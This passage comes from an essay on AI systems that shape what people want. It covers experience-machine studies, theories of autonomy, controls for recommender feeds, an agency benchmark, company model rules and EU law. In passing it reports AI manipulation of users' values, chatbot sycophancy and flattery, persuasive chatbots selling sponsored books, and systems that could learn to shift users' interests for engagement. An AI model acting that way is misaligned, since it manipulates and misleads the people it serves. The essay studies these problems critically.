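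Nozick then imagined machines that would supply what the experience machine lacks. One would turn a person into whatever sort of person she wished to be, and another would produce any result in the world that she would have produced. He was most disturbed by "their living of our lives for us". In 1989 he added that people want to choose freely, and that someone on the experience machine would not be choosing at all.

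Most philosophers share his reluctance. In PhilPapers' 2020 *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said or leaned towards saying that they would not enter the machine, and 13% that they would.

### Turning the experiment round

People may refuse to plug into an experience machine simply because they prefer the life they already have, which psychologists call status-quo bias. To test this, Felipe De Brigard told students that they had been living in such a machine all along and asked whether they wanted to unplug. According to The Chronicle of Higher Education, he used three versions of the question that differed in what awaited the students outside, and only 24 students answered each version.

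Dan Weijers tried to remove the bias another way. In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (Weijers, 2013), participants advised a stranger named Boris, who had unknowingly spent half his life in a machine, where he was much happier, and half in reality. *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* (Rowland, 2017) changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers, 2018) tested how much people's answers depended on their families and friends.

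| Experiment | Choice | Chose reality |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Nozick's original machine | 84% |
| De Brigard | Unplug, knowing nothing about the life outside | 54% |
| De Brigard | Unplug, to be a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% |
| De Brigard | Unplug, to be in a maximum-security prison | 13% |
| Weijers | Advise Boris, who would be happier in the machine | About 45% |
| Rowland | Advise Boris, who would be equally happy either way | 90% |
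| Weijers | Accept or refuse a permanent place in a machine | 58% |
| Weijers | The same, after all one's family and friends have accepted places | 32% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* contrasts the large majority who refuse to enter Nozick's machine with the 13% of students who chose to leave when asked to imagine they were already in one, as evidence of status-quo bias. This comparison exaggerates the effect, because those students expected to wake up in prison. When students knew nothing about the life outside, 13 of 24 chose to leave. If they had cared only about their experiences and also preferred what they were used to, most should have stayed.

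Weijers also broke down the 40-point difference between his results for Nozick's machine and for the Boris scenario. Removing distracting details accounted for 16 points, asking about a stranger for 12, and dividing the stranger's past between machine and reality for another 12. Only the last change was aimed purely at status quo bias, though asking about a stranger may also have reduced it if people are less attached to a stranger's present life than to their own.

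Someone who values reality, but values pleasure more, could send Boris to the machine if it would make him much happier, so Rowland made the two lives equally happy. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland didn't let participants answer that the lives were equally good. But he asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference. His result is reasonable evidence that people think reality matters. It doesn't show how much, because even a slight preference could produce a large majority.

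So status-quo bias weakens Nozick's argument without refuting it. It also affects how people react to Huxley's *Brave New World*. Readers are appalled by the World State, but Lenina, who grew up there, is just as appalled when she visits a reservation where people grow old and mothers raise their own children. Neither reaction is strong evidence about which life is better.

The experience machine is also an imperfect test of self-direction. People in the contented population are not in tanks, and they keep their real friends, whose loss seems to explain much of people's reluctance to plug in. An experiment by Hindriks and Douven is closer to their situation. It replaced the machine with a pill that changes how people feel but not what they perceive, and the share choosing pleasure rose from 29% to 53%.

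Weijers's 2011 and 2012 studies differed in whether choices in the machine were real. In 2011 he told participants that people in it "still made autonomous decisions", and just over 60% said Boris should connect. In 2012 he said that it only felt that way, and about 55% said Boris should connect. The difference is small enough to be chance, and the two groups were different students, so it is hardly any evidence about whether people care about real choice.

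### Autonomy as part of a good life

Mill called individuality "one of the elements of well-being", and thought that a person's way of arranging his life was best because it was his own. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz set three conditions for an autonomous life: the mental abilities to form and pursue plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation. The contented population might meet the first two but is less likely to meet the third, because someone else's system determines what people will find attractive.

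In *Autonomy and Options*, Wall describes someone who has the life she wants, and would get a different one if she wanted that instead, but has no control over it herself. For example, a system might choose her flat, job and town, and get them all right. Wall thinks her life would still lack something because she couldn't shape it. In his second case, a person carefully chooses among several options, then learns that only the one she picked was ever open to her. She may be glad of the result and still feel that her choice was missing something.

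A hedonist can reply that these cases are disturbing only because systems make mistakes and people are used to needing control. Wall doesn't try to refute this. He openly assumes that autonomy is good for people whether or not they want it, and works out what follows.

On that assumption, it matters little whether the population voted for its situation. Wall distinguishes having once chosen a life autonomously from continuing to make one's own decisions, and thinks the second is what makes life better. People may still bind themselves, as they do when they marry, provided they have enough left to decide afterwards. Ruth gave up very little when she asked for a calmer hobby, far less than a population would give up by asking a machine to choose all its future goals.

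But Wall also treats autonomy as one good among several. A population that lost it could still be better off overall if it gained enough in health, friendship or knowledge. Raz thought autonomy was essential to living well in modern societies built around individual choice, but he accepted that people in other societies could live good lives without it. So even philosophers who value autonomy highly need not think the contented population is badly off.

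### Respect and knowing best

Kantians are less concerned with how autonomy benefits a person's life. By autonomy, Kant meant the ability to give oneself the moral law, which is very different from making personal choices such as which hobbies to pursue. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that, for Kantians, people owe one another respect because they have this ability. Overriding someone's decision for her own good can therefore wrong her even if it helps her, as a doctor might by secretly giving a patient life-saving treatment she has refused.

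In the same way, engineers who changed adults' goals without permission would wrong them, however happy they became. Children are a harder case because someone has to give them their first goals. A Kantian can ask whether those who raise them also help them question what they have learned. But if people's goals drifted without anyone intending it, it is hard to say who failed to respect whom. Respect also limits what anyone could do to rescue contented adults, since forcing them to live differently would override their decisions again.

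There is also a practical case for letting people run their own lives. Mill argued in *On Liberty* that people usually know their own feelings and circumstances far better than anyone else does. This was a good argument against interference by Victorian officials, but it weakens as machines learn more about people. If a machine could reliably predict that an accountant would be happier as a gardener, the practical case would favour taking its advice. But as with Leila's train films, a correct prediction would prove little if the machine had helped create his liking for gardening.

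### Ends that nobody chose

In much religious and communal thought, choosing one's own goals isn't especially important. Cavalli cites the historian J. B. Schneewind, who found that European moral thinkers before Kant mostly asked "whom and why must I obey?" and answered with God, nature or a rational cosmic order. The political theorist Michael Sandel criticises the idea of an "unencumbered self" that exists before its ties to other people. A woman who looks after the shrine her family has kept for three hundred years may never have chosen the duty, and may find it odd to think she should have. Some Buddhist traditions go further and doubt that there is an independent self that could direct its goals.

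This doesn't mean that any goal people are given is acceptable. A Benedictine monk would object to soma because it distracts people from God, whether or not they chose to take it. He might find it harder to judge machines that raised everybody to be devout and kind to their neighbours. Some believers would welcome such machines. Others think God wants people to love him freely, and would object for much the same reason as Mill.

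A communitarian could also say that members of a tradition argue about it and change it together. People with a flawless feed, by contrast, may share all their goals without having helped to make any of them.

### Mistakes that nobody can correct

Someone who sees no value in autonomy itself can still worry that people's goals are mistaken. In 1750 many people in Britain were content with the slave trade. If a machine had locked in their goals then, later generations might have remained content with it. Hedonists can object to that too, because they count the suffering of the enslaved people.

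Even people whose goals harm nobody may need to revise them when circumstances change. People who care only about today's pleasures may not maintain a sea wall that protects them from future floods. In Huxley's *Brave New World*, Mond forbids the publication of a new theory in biology, without finding out whether it is right, because it might lead people to think that life has some purpose beyond happiness.

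Machines could revise people's goals for them, but someone would have to notice when the machines were wrong. A system that checked its revisions by measuring contentment would miss these mistakes, because people could be content with the wrong goals.

This argument has limits, because people also revise good ends into bad ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a machine has a 90% chance of choosing good ends for people and then fixes them permanently, while people left to themselves would pursue bad ends for a fifth of their history. The people with fixed ends do better on average, because the expected share of their history spent on bad ends is only a tenth. But they also have a 10% chance of pursuing bad ends for all of it. Whether to take that risk depends on how bad the worst ends are and on how anyone could know that the 90% was right. A machine that suggested ends and let people reject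 them would avoid much of the problem.

### Power over what people want

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, someone whose education left her unable to question her own attitudes would in effect be governed by her "programmers". This suggests a different worry about what the programmers might do next. In *Republicanism* (1997), the philosopher Philip Pettit argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master can mistreat him whenever he likes. Ruan cites work by Maas (2023) that applies this idea of domination to machine-learning systems whose owners answer to nobody.

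Power over what people want is unusually hard for them to resist. An ordinary tyrant has to worry that resentful subjects will eventually overthrow him. A ruler who sets what people want can make them content with whatever he does next, including giving them less. Their contentment would then be no evidence that he was treating them well.

Parents have something like this power over young children, but children grow up, and neighbours, teachers and courts can step in. If a company held the same power over adults, a new owner could change those adults' goals without their objecting. If nobody controlled the system, people might have no master to fear, but mistakes would be just as hard to correct.

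Someone who cares only about results will find this argument weaker if the ruler is certain to stay kind. Pettit would still object to people's dependence on the ruler, but he would then be valuing freedom from a master for its own sake, which is close to valuing autonomy.

### What each position would count as a loss

The last column of the table supposes that the people had knowingly chosen their situation and could still question and leave it.

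| Position | Loss to the contented population | If they had chosen it and could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Hedonism | None, while the happiness lasts | None |
| Preference satisfaction | None now, though the first generation may have wanted to keep its old ends | None |
| Autonomy as part of a good life | A real good, which other goods may outweigh | Smaller, if they go on making choices |
| Respect for persons | Someone wronged them by changing them without permission | Little or none |
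| Autonomy as a tool | None, if the machines know better | None |
| Communal and religious views | Depends on whether the ends are worthy | Still depends on the ends |
| Error correction | The ability to find and correct mistaken ends | Much smaller |
| Non-domination | Protection from whoever sets their ends | Much smaller, if leaving is a real option |

Like Mill, a hedonist and a religious believer can both object to giving anyone permanent, unchecked power over what people want. The hedonist has reason to fear that a ruler might stop caring about happiness, and the believer has reason to fear that a ruler might turn people against God. They disagree with Mill mainly about an imaginary population whose goals are certain to be good and whose rulers are certain to stay kind, and nobody could give a real population that assurance.

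## What could keep people in charge of their own goals?

Designers, companies and lawmakers have proposed several ways to protect people's control over their own wants, and most people will first encounter one of these as a settings page.

### Feeds that take instructions

Since October 2026, people have been able to tell Facebook in ordinary words what they want to see more or less of. They can also edit the list of interests that its software has inferred from their behaviour (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). Instagram has a similar list.

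In *CLEAR*, Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta's system works. A language model reads a person's recent activity and proposes interests, such as painting. The software then searches her history for posts that support each one, drops the poorly supported interests, and shows her some of the rest. If she adds or removes an interest, the system stores her edit separately from its own guesses, and the edit takes precedence until she changes it.

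Adding an interest is difficult because the recommender has little information about which painting videos she would like. So the system fetches videos on the topic, temporarily raises their ranking, and can reserve a few of the top places for them. It also counts how many she has seen, to avoid flooding her feed. Her reactions then become ordinary training data. The control does change what people see. In a randomised test, the researchers removed these aids one after another, and each removal lowered the share of newly added interests that produced a matching video the same day by between 8.7 and 13.7 percentage points.

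In one study, 393 users rated about 88.5% of the interests on their lists as accurate. But Leila would also rate "steam trains" as accurate. Her list shows the interests the system has inferred, but not how much the system helped create them.

### When behaviour contradicts the instruction

Suppose the woman who stays up for another episode asks for fewer clips of the series, then watches every clip that still appears. The system has to choose whether to follow her request or her viewing. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) gives the example of someone who reads about an illness for two weeks because a friend is being tested for it. The friend turns out to be fine, but the feed may keep showing material about the illness. Trattner notes that people also finish videos because they are frightened or want to check whether the videos are true.

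A political news recommender built for an experiment shows how designers settle conflicts between what a user does and what she says she wants. In *How Does Empowering Users with Greater System Control Affect News Filter Bubbles?*, Liu, Shivaram and colleagues (2026) scored each article by the formula *s* = λ*b* + (1 − λ)*w*. Here *b* is the predicted chance that the user will vote for the article, based on her past votes, and *w* is how well it matches the topics and political leanings she has set on a panel of sliders. A larger λ gives more weight to her past votes and less to her slider settings.

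In an invented example, a man asks for local politics but keeps voting for scandals. A scandal gets 0.9 for behaviour and 0.2 for his stated wishes, while a report on the council gets 0.4 and 0.8. If the two count equally, the council report scores higher, by 0.60 to 0.55. If behaviour counts for 70%, the scandal scores higher, by 0.69 to 0.52. The sliders let him change his stated wishes (*w*) but not how much they count relative to his behaviour (λ).

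Meta combines people's instructions with its existing signals, according to Trattner. *Meta publishes explainer on Your Algorithm controls* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that an added interest gets extra weight only for a limited period. On Threads, Meta's text-based network, requests to the algorithm last three days, according to PPC Land's *Meta lets Threads users boss the algorithm around for three days*. That is long enough to follow a basketball final but too short to develop a new hobby.

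Trattner wants an explicit pause or removal to last for its stated time unless the user changes it, while a softer "show less" could adapt to the user's behaviour. This seems right, though people's stated wishes aren't always wiser than their behaviour. A man may ask for lectures on Roman history because he would like to be someone who watches them. If he skips forty in a row, the system could ask whether he still wants them, which would be better than silently dropping them or continuing to show them.

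Companies can also use people's stated wishes to raise engagement. According to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*, one prediction Instagram uses for ranking is how likely someone would be to click "Interested" if offered the button. Meta also surveys Facebook users about how well a video matches their interests. Its *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI model based on user feedback* (2026) lists people returning to the app more often as one benefit of better matching. Better matching may well be good for users, but a system trained on such answers could still learn to change their interests if that raised the scores.

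### What people do with more control

Liu and colleagues gave half of their 102 American participants the sliders, while the other half could only vote articles up or down. People with sliders became more aware of how one-sided their recommendations were. Those who started with extreme articles were more likely than people without sliders to steer towards milder ones, but those who started with mild articles were somewhat more likely to steer towards extremes. In both groups, the articles became less politically varied.

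The result is disappointing for anyone who hoped that control would broaden people's reading. It is less clear what it shows about self-direction, because a person can decide, on reflection, that she would rather not read the other side's columnists. The study was small and short, and it didn't measure whether people still approved of their settings a month later.

Another difficulty is that people often can't say what they want. *From Passive Feeds to Guided Discovery* (2026) points out that most research on user control assumes people know which setting to change, when they may only sense that something is wrong. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to help by having an AI interview people about what a feed was for, which topics belonged in it, and which kinds of post would spoil it. All 400 participants first wrote a description of their ideal feed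 alone. Some then had the interview, and the rest revised their descriptions using similar written instructions.

After the interview, 48% preferred the new feed to the one from their original description, 29% preferred the original, and 23% had no preference. People who revised alone split almost evenly. The interview therefore seems to have helped, though it may also have created some wishes rather than only uncovering existing ones. The interviewer suggested directions and gave examples, and some people may have adopted an idea because the interviewer offered it, as with the pictures of coffee shops. Kanwal and Tran cite decades of research finding that the way someone asks about a preference helps to form it.

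Researchers have also tried ranking posts by what people say they value. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young American adults designed feeds for imaginary people with stated values, and the paper concludes that ranking by stated values could usefully complement ranking by engagement. Participants thought platforms keep using engagement because it suits the platforms' incentives. The ranking challenge showed that altered feeds can slightly reduce hostility between parties, but researchers chose that aim. Few standard accuracy measures check whether a recommender honours people's explicit wishes, according to *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us* (2025).

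### Assistants that ask

An assistant could protect people's goals by helping them think instead of telling them what to do. In *The philosophic turn for AI agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that people may be overwhelmed by the number of choices in modern life without AI, but that if they use it, they may let software set their priorities, which he calls "autocomplete for life". He proposes AI that works more like Socrates, asking questions that advance a person's inquiry while keeping the complexity manageable.

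Koralus also argues that people learn partly by trying different things and noticing each other's mistakes. If one system steers millions of them towards the same answer, they lose that variety, even if the answer is reasonable.

Buijsman and colleagues make more specific proposals for AI that supports decisions at work. Designers could add warnings when a system is likely to be wrong, divide the work so that people still practise their judgement, and slow some choices down enough for people to notice what they are giving up. Chatbots have simple ways of slowing people down. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), OpenAI announced reminders to take a break during long sessions, though a reminder based on session length doesn't show whether the user is glad to have spent the time that way.

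An assistant that only asks questions still influences people, as Rahman and colleagues found when their supposedly neutral chatbots briefly shifted people's values. Asking someone what a job would do for her career directs her attention to her career and away from her partner. Socrates tended to ask questions that led people to the conclusions he wanted.

*HumanAgencyBench* (2025), by Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, tests what assistants do in practice. Language models write simulated requests from users and grade the replies on whether the assistant:

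- asks clarifying questions when it needs to;
- avoids manipulating the user's values;
- corrects misinformation;
- leaves important decisions to the user;
- encourages learning;
- keeps appropriate social boundaries.

The assistants tested gave low to moderate support for human agency overall, and more capable models weren't consistently better. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation. A single total score would have hidden this weakness on the item most closely related to people's goals.

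The benchmark measures what an assistant writes, not how it affects the reader. An assistant could score well by adding a question to every reply, which would irritate people without making them more self-directed. The items also assume that a good assistant corrects false beliefs but leaves values alone, whereas Socrates in Plato's dialogues often tried to shake people's values. A useful follow-up would give people different assistants for several months, then test how well they make a decision alone and whether they can explain it.

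### Rules that companies set for their models

AI companies also write rules for how their models should treat users. OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public version of its rules, in October 2026, and "human agency" is now one of the document's five values. But the Spec's foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and a person's instructions are normally the best evidence of that. Earlier versions already prohibited models from steering users in pursuit of the models' own agenda.

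Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, has similar rules. Claude should influence people only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound arguments, and should be wary of any influence it would not be comfortable disclosing. The constitution accepts reliance on Claude that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, and Claude can write it for them. If they have said they want to improve, Claude should help them learn.

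This is close to Frankfurt's test and has the same weakness. On reflection, Leila with a flawless feed would also endorse her reliance on it. The constitution's other rules help, because an assistant that used only honest arguments would find it harder to produce such an endorsement.

Respecting someone's agency can conflict with doing what they ask. In the same 2025 post, OpenAI wrote that ChatGPT should not answer a question like "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" but should help the user think it through. That is sensible for someone who is undecided and upset. But a woman who has thought about it for a year, talked to her sister and now wants a blunt opinion may feel that the assistant has chosen for her how to make the decision.

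A company's written rules for its AI models don't guarantee how the models will behave, as Claude's sycophancy about relationships showed. Companies may be tempted to tolerate flattery, since people tend to prefer chatbots that flatter them. They can also change their own rules. Publishing the rules at least lets outsiders compare them with what the models do.

### Limits on changing a person

All these measures apply to one feed or one conversation at a time, but people's wants may change over years. Carroll and colleagues showed that each of eight objectives for a system that can change what people want fails in some cases. In response, Kanwal and Tran let a system pursue its best estimate of a person's well-being, but only within five limits on how it is allowed to change that person. The last column of the table gives an objection to each limit when used alone.

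| Limit | What the system must avoid | How it could comply and still do harm |
|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Lasting conflict between her urges, goals, commitments and values | End the conflict by weakening her values |
| Reflective endorsement | Results she would reject when she looks back | Change her until she approves |
| Bounded influence | Large or rapid shifts in what she wants | Make small shifts that all serve its owner |
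| Epistemic integrity | Making the factual beliefs behind her preferences less accurate | Mislead her with carefully selected truths |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | Closing off her options while it is unsure what she wants | Be confident and wrong |

The limits work better in combination, because a system that could change someone only a little, and only without misleading her, could not easily engineer her approval.

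Bounded influence is the most original of the five, and its mathematics shows how much the designers must decide. At each step *t*, let Δ(*t*) be the distance between the preferences a person is expected to have with the system and those she would be expected to have under some baseline. The system must keep the sum of Δ(*t*) over the whole period below a budget *B*, and each Δ(*t*) below a ceiling δ.

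Suppose we score Leila's liking for trains from 0 to 1, and it would have stayed at 0.1 without the feed. If the feed raises it to 0.5 and it stays there, Δ is 0.4 every week, which adds up to 20.8 over a year and 41.6 over two. A lasting change therefore uses up any fixed budget if the period is long enough, however gradual it was and however glad she is of it. Kanwal and Tran intend the ceiling to limit the speed of change, but as written it limits how far her liking can be from what it would have been without the feed. A jump from 0.1 to 0.5 in one week passes if δ is above 0.4, and a slow rise to 0.5 over a year needs the same δ. To limit speed, the rule would have to cap how much Δ can grow from one week to the next.

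The baseline matters even more. Kanwal and Tran suggest using minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education. They concede that a baseline of no intervention fails people already on a bad path, such as addicts, who may need a large change. Ruth asked for a change, so a strict limit could have stopped the assistant from helping her.

Nobody has tested the proposal, and Kanwal and Tran call it a sketch. A company would first need to measure what people want and predict what they would have wanted otherwise, which researchers have barely begun to do in experiments on feeds. Regulators could soonest use Kanwal and Tran's suggestion that requirements should rise with a system's influence. A companion someone talks to every day would then face stricter requirements than a currency converter.

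### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban applies when all of these are true:

- The system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
- Their aim or effect is to distort someone's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision.
- She makes a decision she would not otherwise have made.
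- This causes significant harm to her or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban applies even if the company didn't intend the harm, and fines can reach €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the harm must be significant, which excludes much of what worries people about engineered preferences. The chatbot that talked people into buying sponsored books may well have impaired their decisions, but a poorly chosen novel is not significant harm. A chatbot that did the same with pensions could meet the threshold. The ban doesn't cover Leila's feed, because it used no deception and left her with a harmless hobby.

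The threshold makes sense because, without it, regulators would have to judge every advert and persuasive chatbot, and philosophers can't agree on what manipulation is. But it also means a system could change people's wants considerably without breaking any law, as long as the new wants did no visible damage.

The EU's Digital Services Act deals with platforms more directly. Trattner explains that platforms must describe the main parameters of their recommender systems and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer at least one recommendation option that doesn't rely on profiling. European Commission guidelines from 2025 recommend that children be able to reset their feeds completely and permanently, and that their feedback have lasting effects. The guidelines are voluntary, but the Commission uses them when judging whether platforms are meeting their duties.

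Officials have also begun to act against designs that make a service hard to stop using. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's endless scrolling, automatic play, notifications and personalised recommendations broke the Digital Services Act. New York passed a law in 2024 restricting feeds that use minors' personal data to choose what to show them, unless a parent consents. Both rely less on proof that someone was tricked than the AI Act's ban does. But neither addresses a feed that people could easily leave but don't want to. In mid-November 2026, the Commission was still preparing its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act, which may cover unfair personalisation.

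Labels and disclosure are the cheapest legal remedy, but "Sponsored" labels did little to make the bookselling chatbot less persuasive. As Trattner says, settings can't replace safe defaults for people who never open them.

### The protector's dilemma

Each of these protections needs some idea of good influence. Somebody has to choose λ, the benchmark's items, the baseline or the level of harm. If millions of people then use the result, that choice will shape what they want, which is the kind of power the protection was meant to limit.

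One response is to aim for neutrality, which means that designers try not to have a view about what users should become. Their feed can still affect people, just as a librarian has to put some books on the front table. But she can choose them by date or by request, without trying to make readers more devout or ambitious. Neutrality matters more as systems grow. Parents who are wrong about what is worth wanting mislead one family, but a company with a billion users could spread the same mistake so widely that few unaffected people would be left to notice it.

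Cass Sunstein's work on nudges contains the usual objection that every choice is framed somehow, so someone is always nudging. Koralus answers that this conclusion is too hasty. An employer enrolling staff in a pension can make joining the default, make staying out the default, or require everyone to choose. Requiring a choice forces people to fill in a form, but it needn't push them either way if the wording is fair. Koralus adds that many choices come out about the same however they are worded. Old cities have layouts that nobody planned, and calling those layouts urban planning hides the difference between a street that grew up over centuries and one somebody designed. A liberal government also has to distinguish what it does from what it merely allows, or it would be responsible for everything.

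Koralus is right that unavoidable influence doesn't justify deliberate steering. But his reply works better for pension forms than for feeds, because nobody can force people to make a choice about every post. He partly concedes this when he grants that some defaults must remain because attention is limited. A chronological feed isn't fully neutral, since it favours whoever posts most, and leaving an existing system alone is hardly neutral if it is already tuned for watch time.

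Kanwal and Tran draw the opposite conclusion. Since no design is neutral, they want designers to state their standard so that people can examine it. Societies already shape wants openly, as when schools try to make children fair-minded or health campaigns try to make smoking less attractive. A hidden standard also shapes what people want, but nobody has to answer for it. Open shaping is at its best when people choose it for themselves. A novice enters a monastery partly because she expects the life to change what she wants. She can read the rule she will live by, and she usually spends at least a year under it before taking vows.

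Openness has limits too, as the "Sponsored" labels showed. Someone who has lived under a standard for years may approve of it because it has changed her. Comparing her approval before and after has the same problem as in the case of Bob and Diana, whose numbers were identical. A company that offers a choice of openly described feeds also decides which feeds people can choose from.

Neutrality makes most sense for defaults, especially in systems that almost everyone uses, because the people affected have not agreed to be changed. Open shaping makes most sense when someone has asked for it, can try it first and can stop. This suggests that refusals should last longer than permissions. If Leila tells her feed to stop showing her trains, the instruction should last until she withdraws it, but if Ruth lets an assistant change her evenings, her permission should lapse after a few weeks unless she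 renews it, ideally after a week without the films.

This still relies on the standard that people should be able to notice how something is changing them and refuse it. That standard isn't neutral. A community that thinks children should grow up never questioning its way of life would reject it, and so might a person who finds constant choosing exhausting and would gladly let someone or something else choose for them permanently. The best defence is that if a protector turns out to be wrong about the standard, people will still be able to say so.
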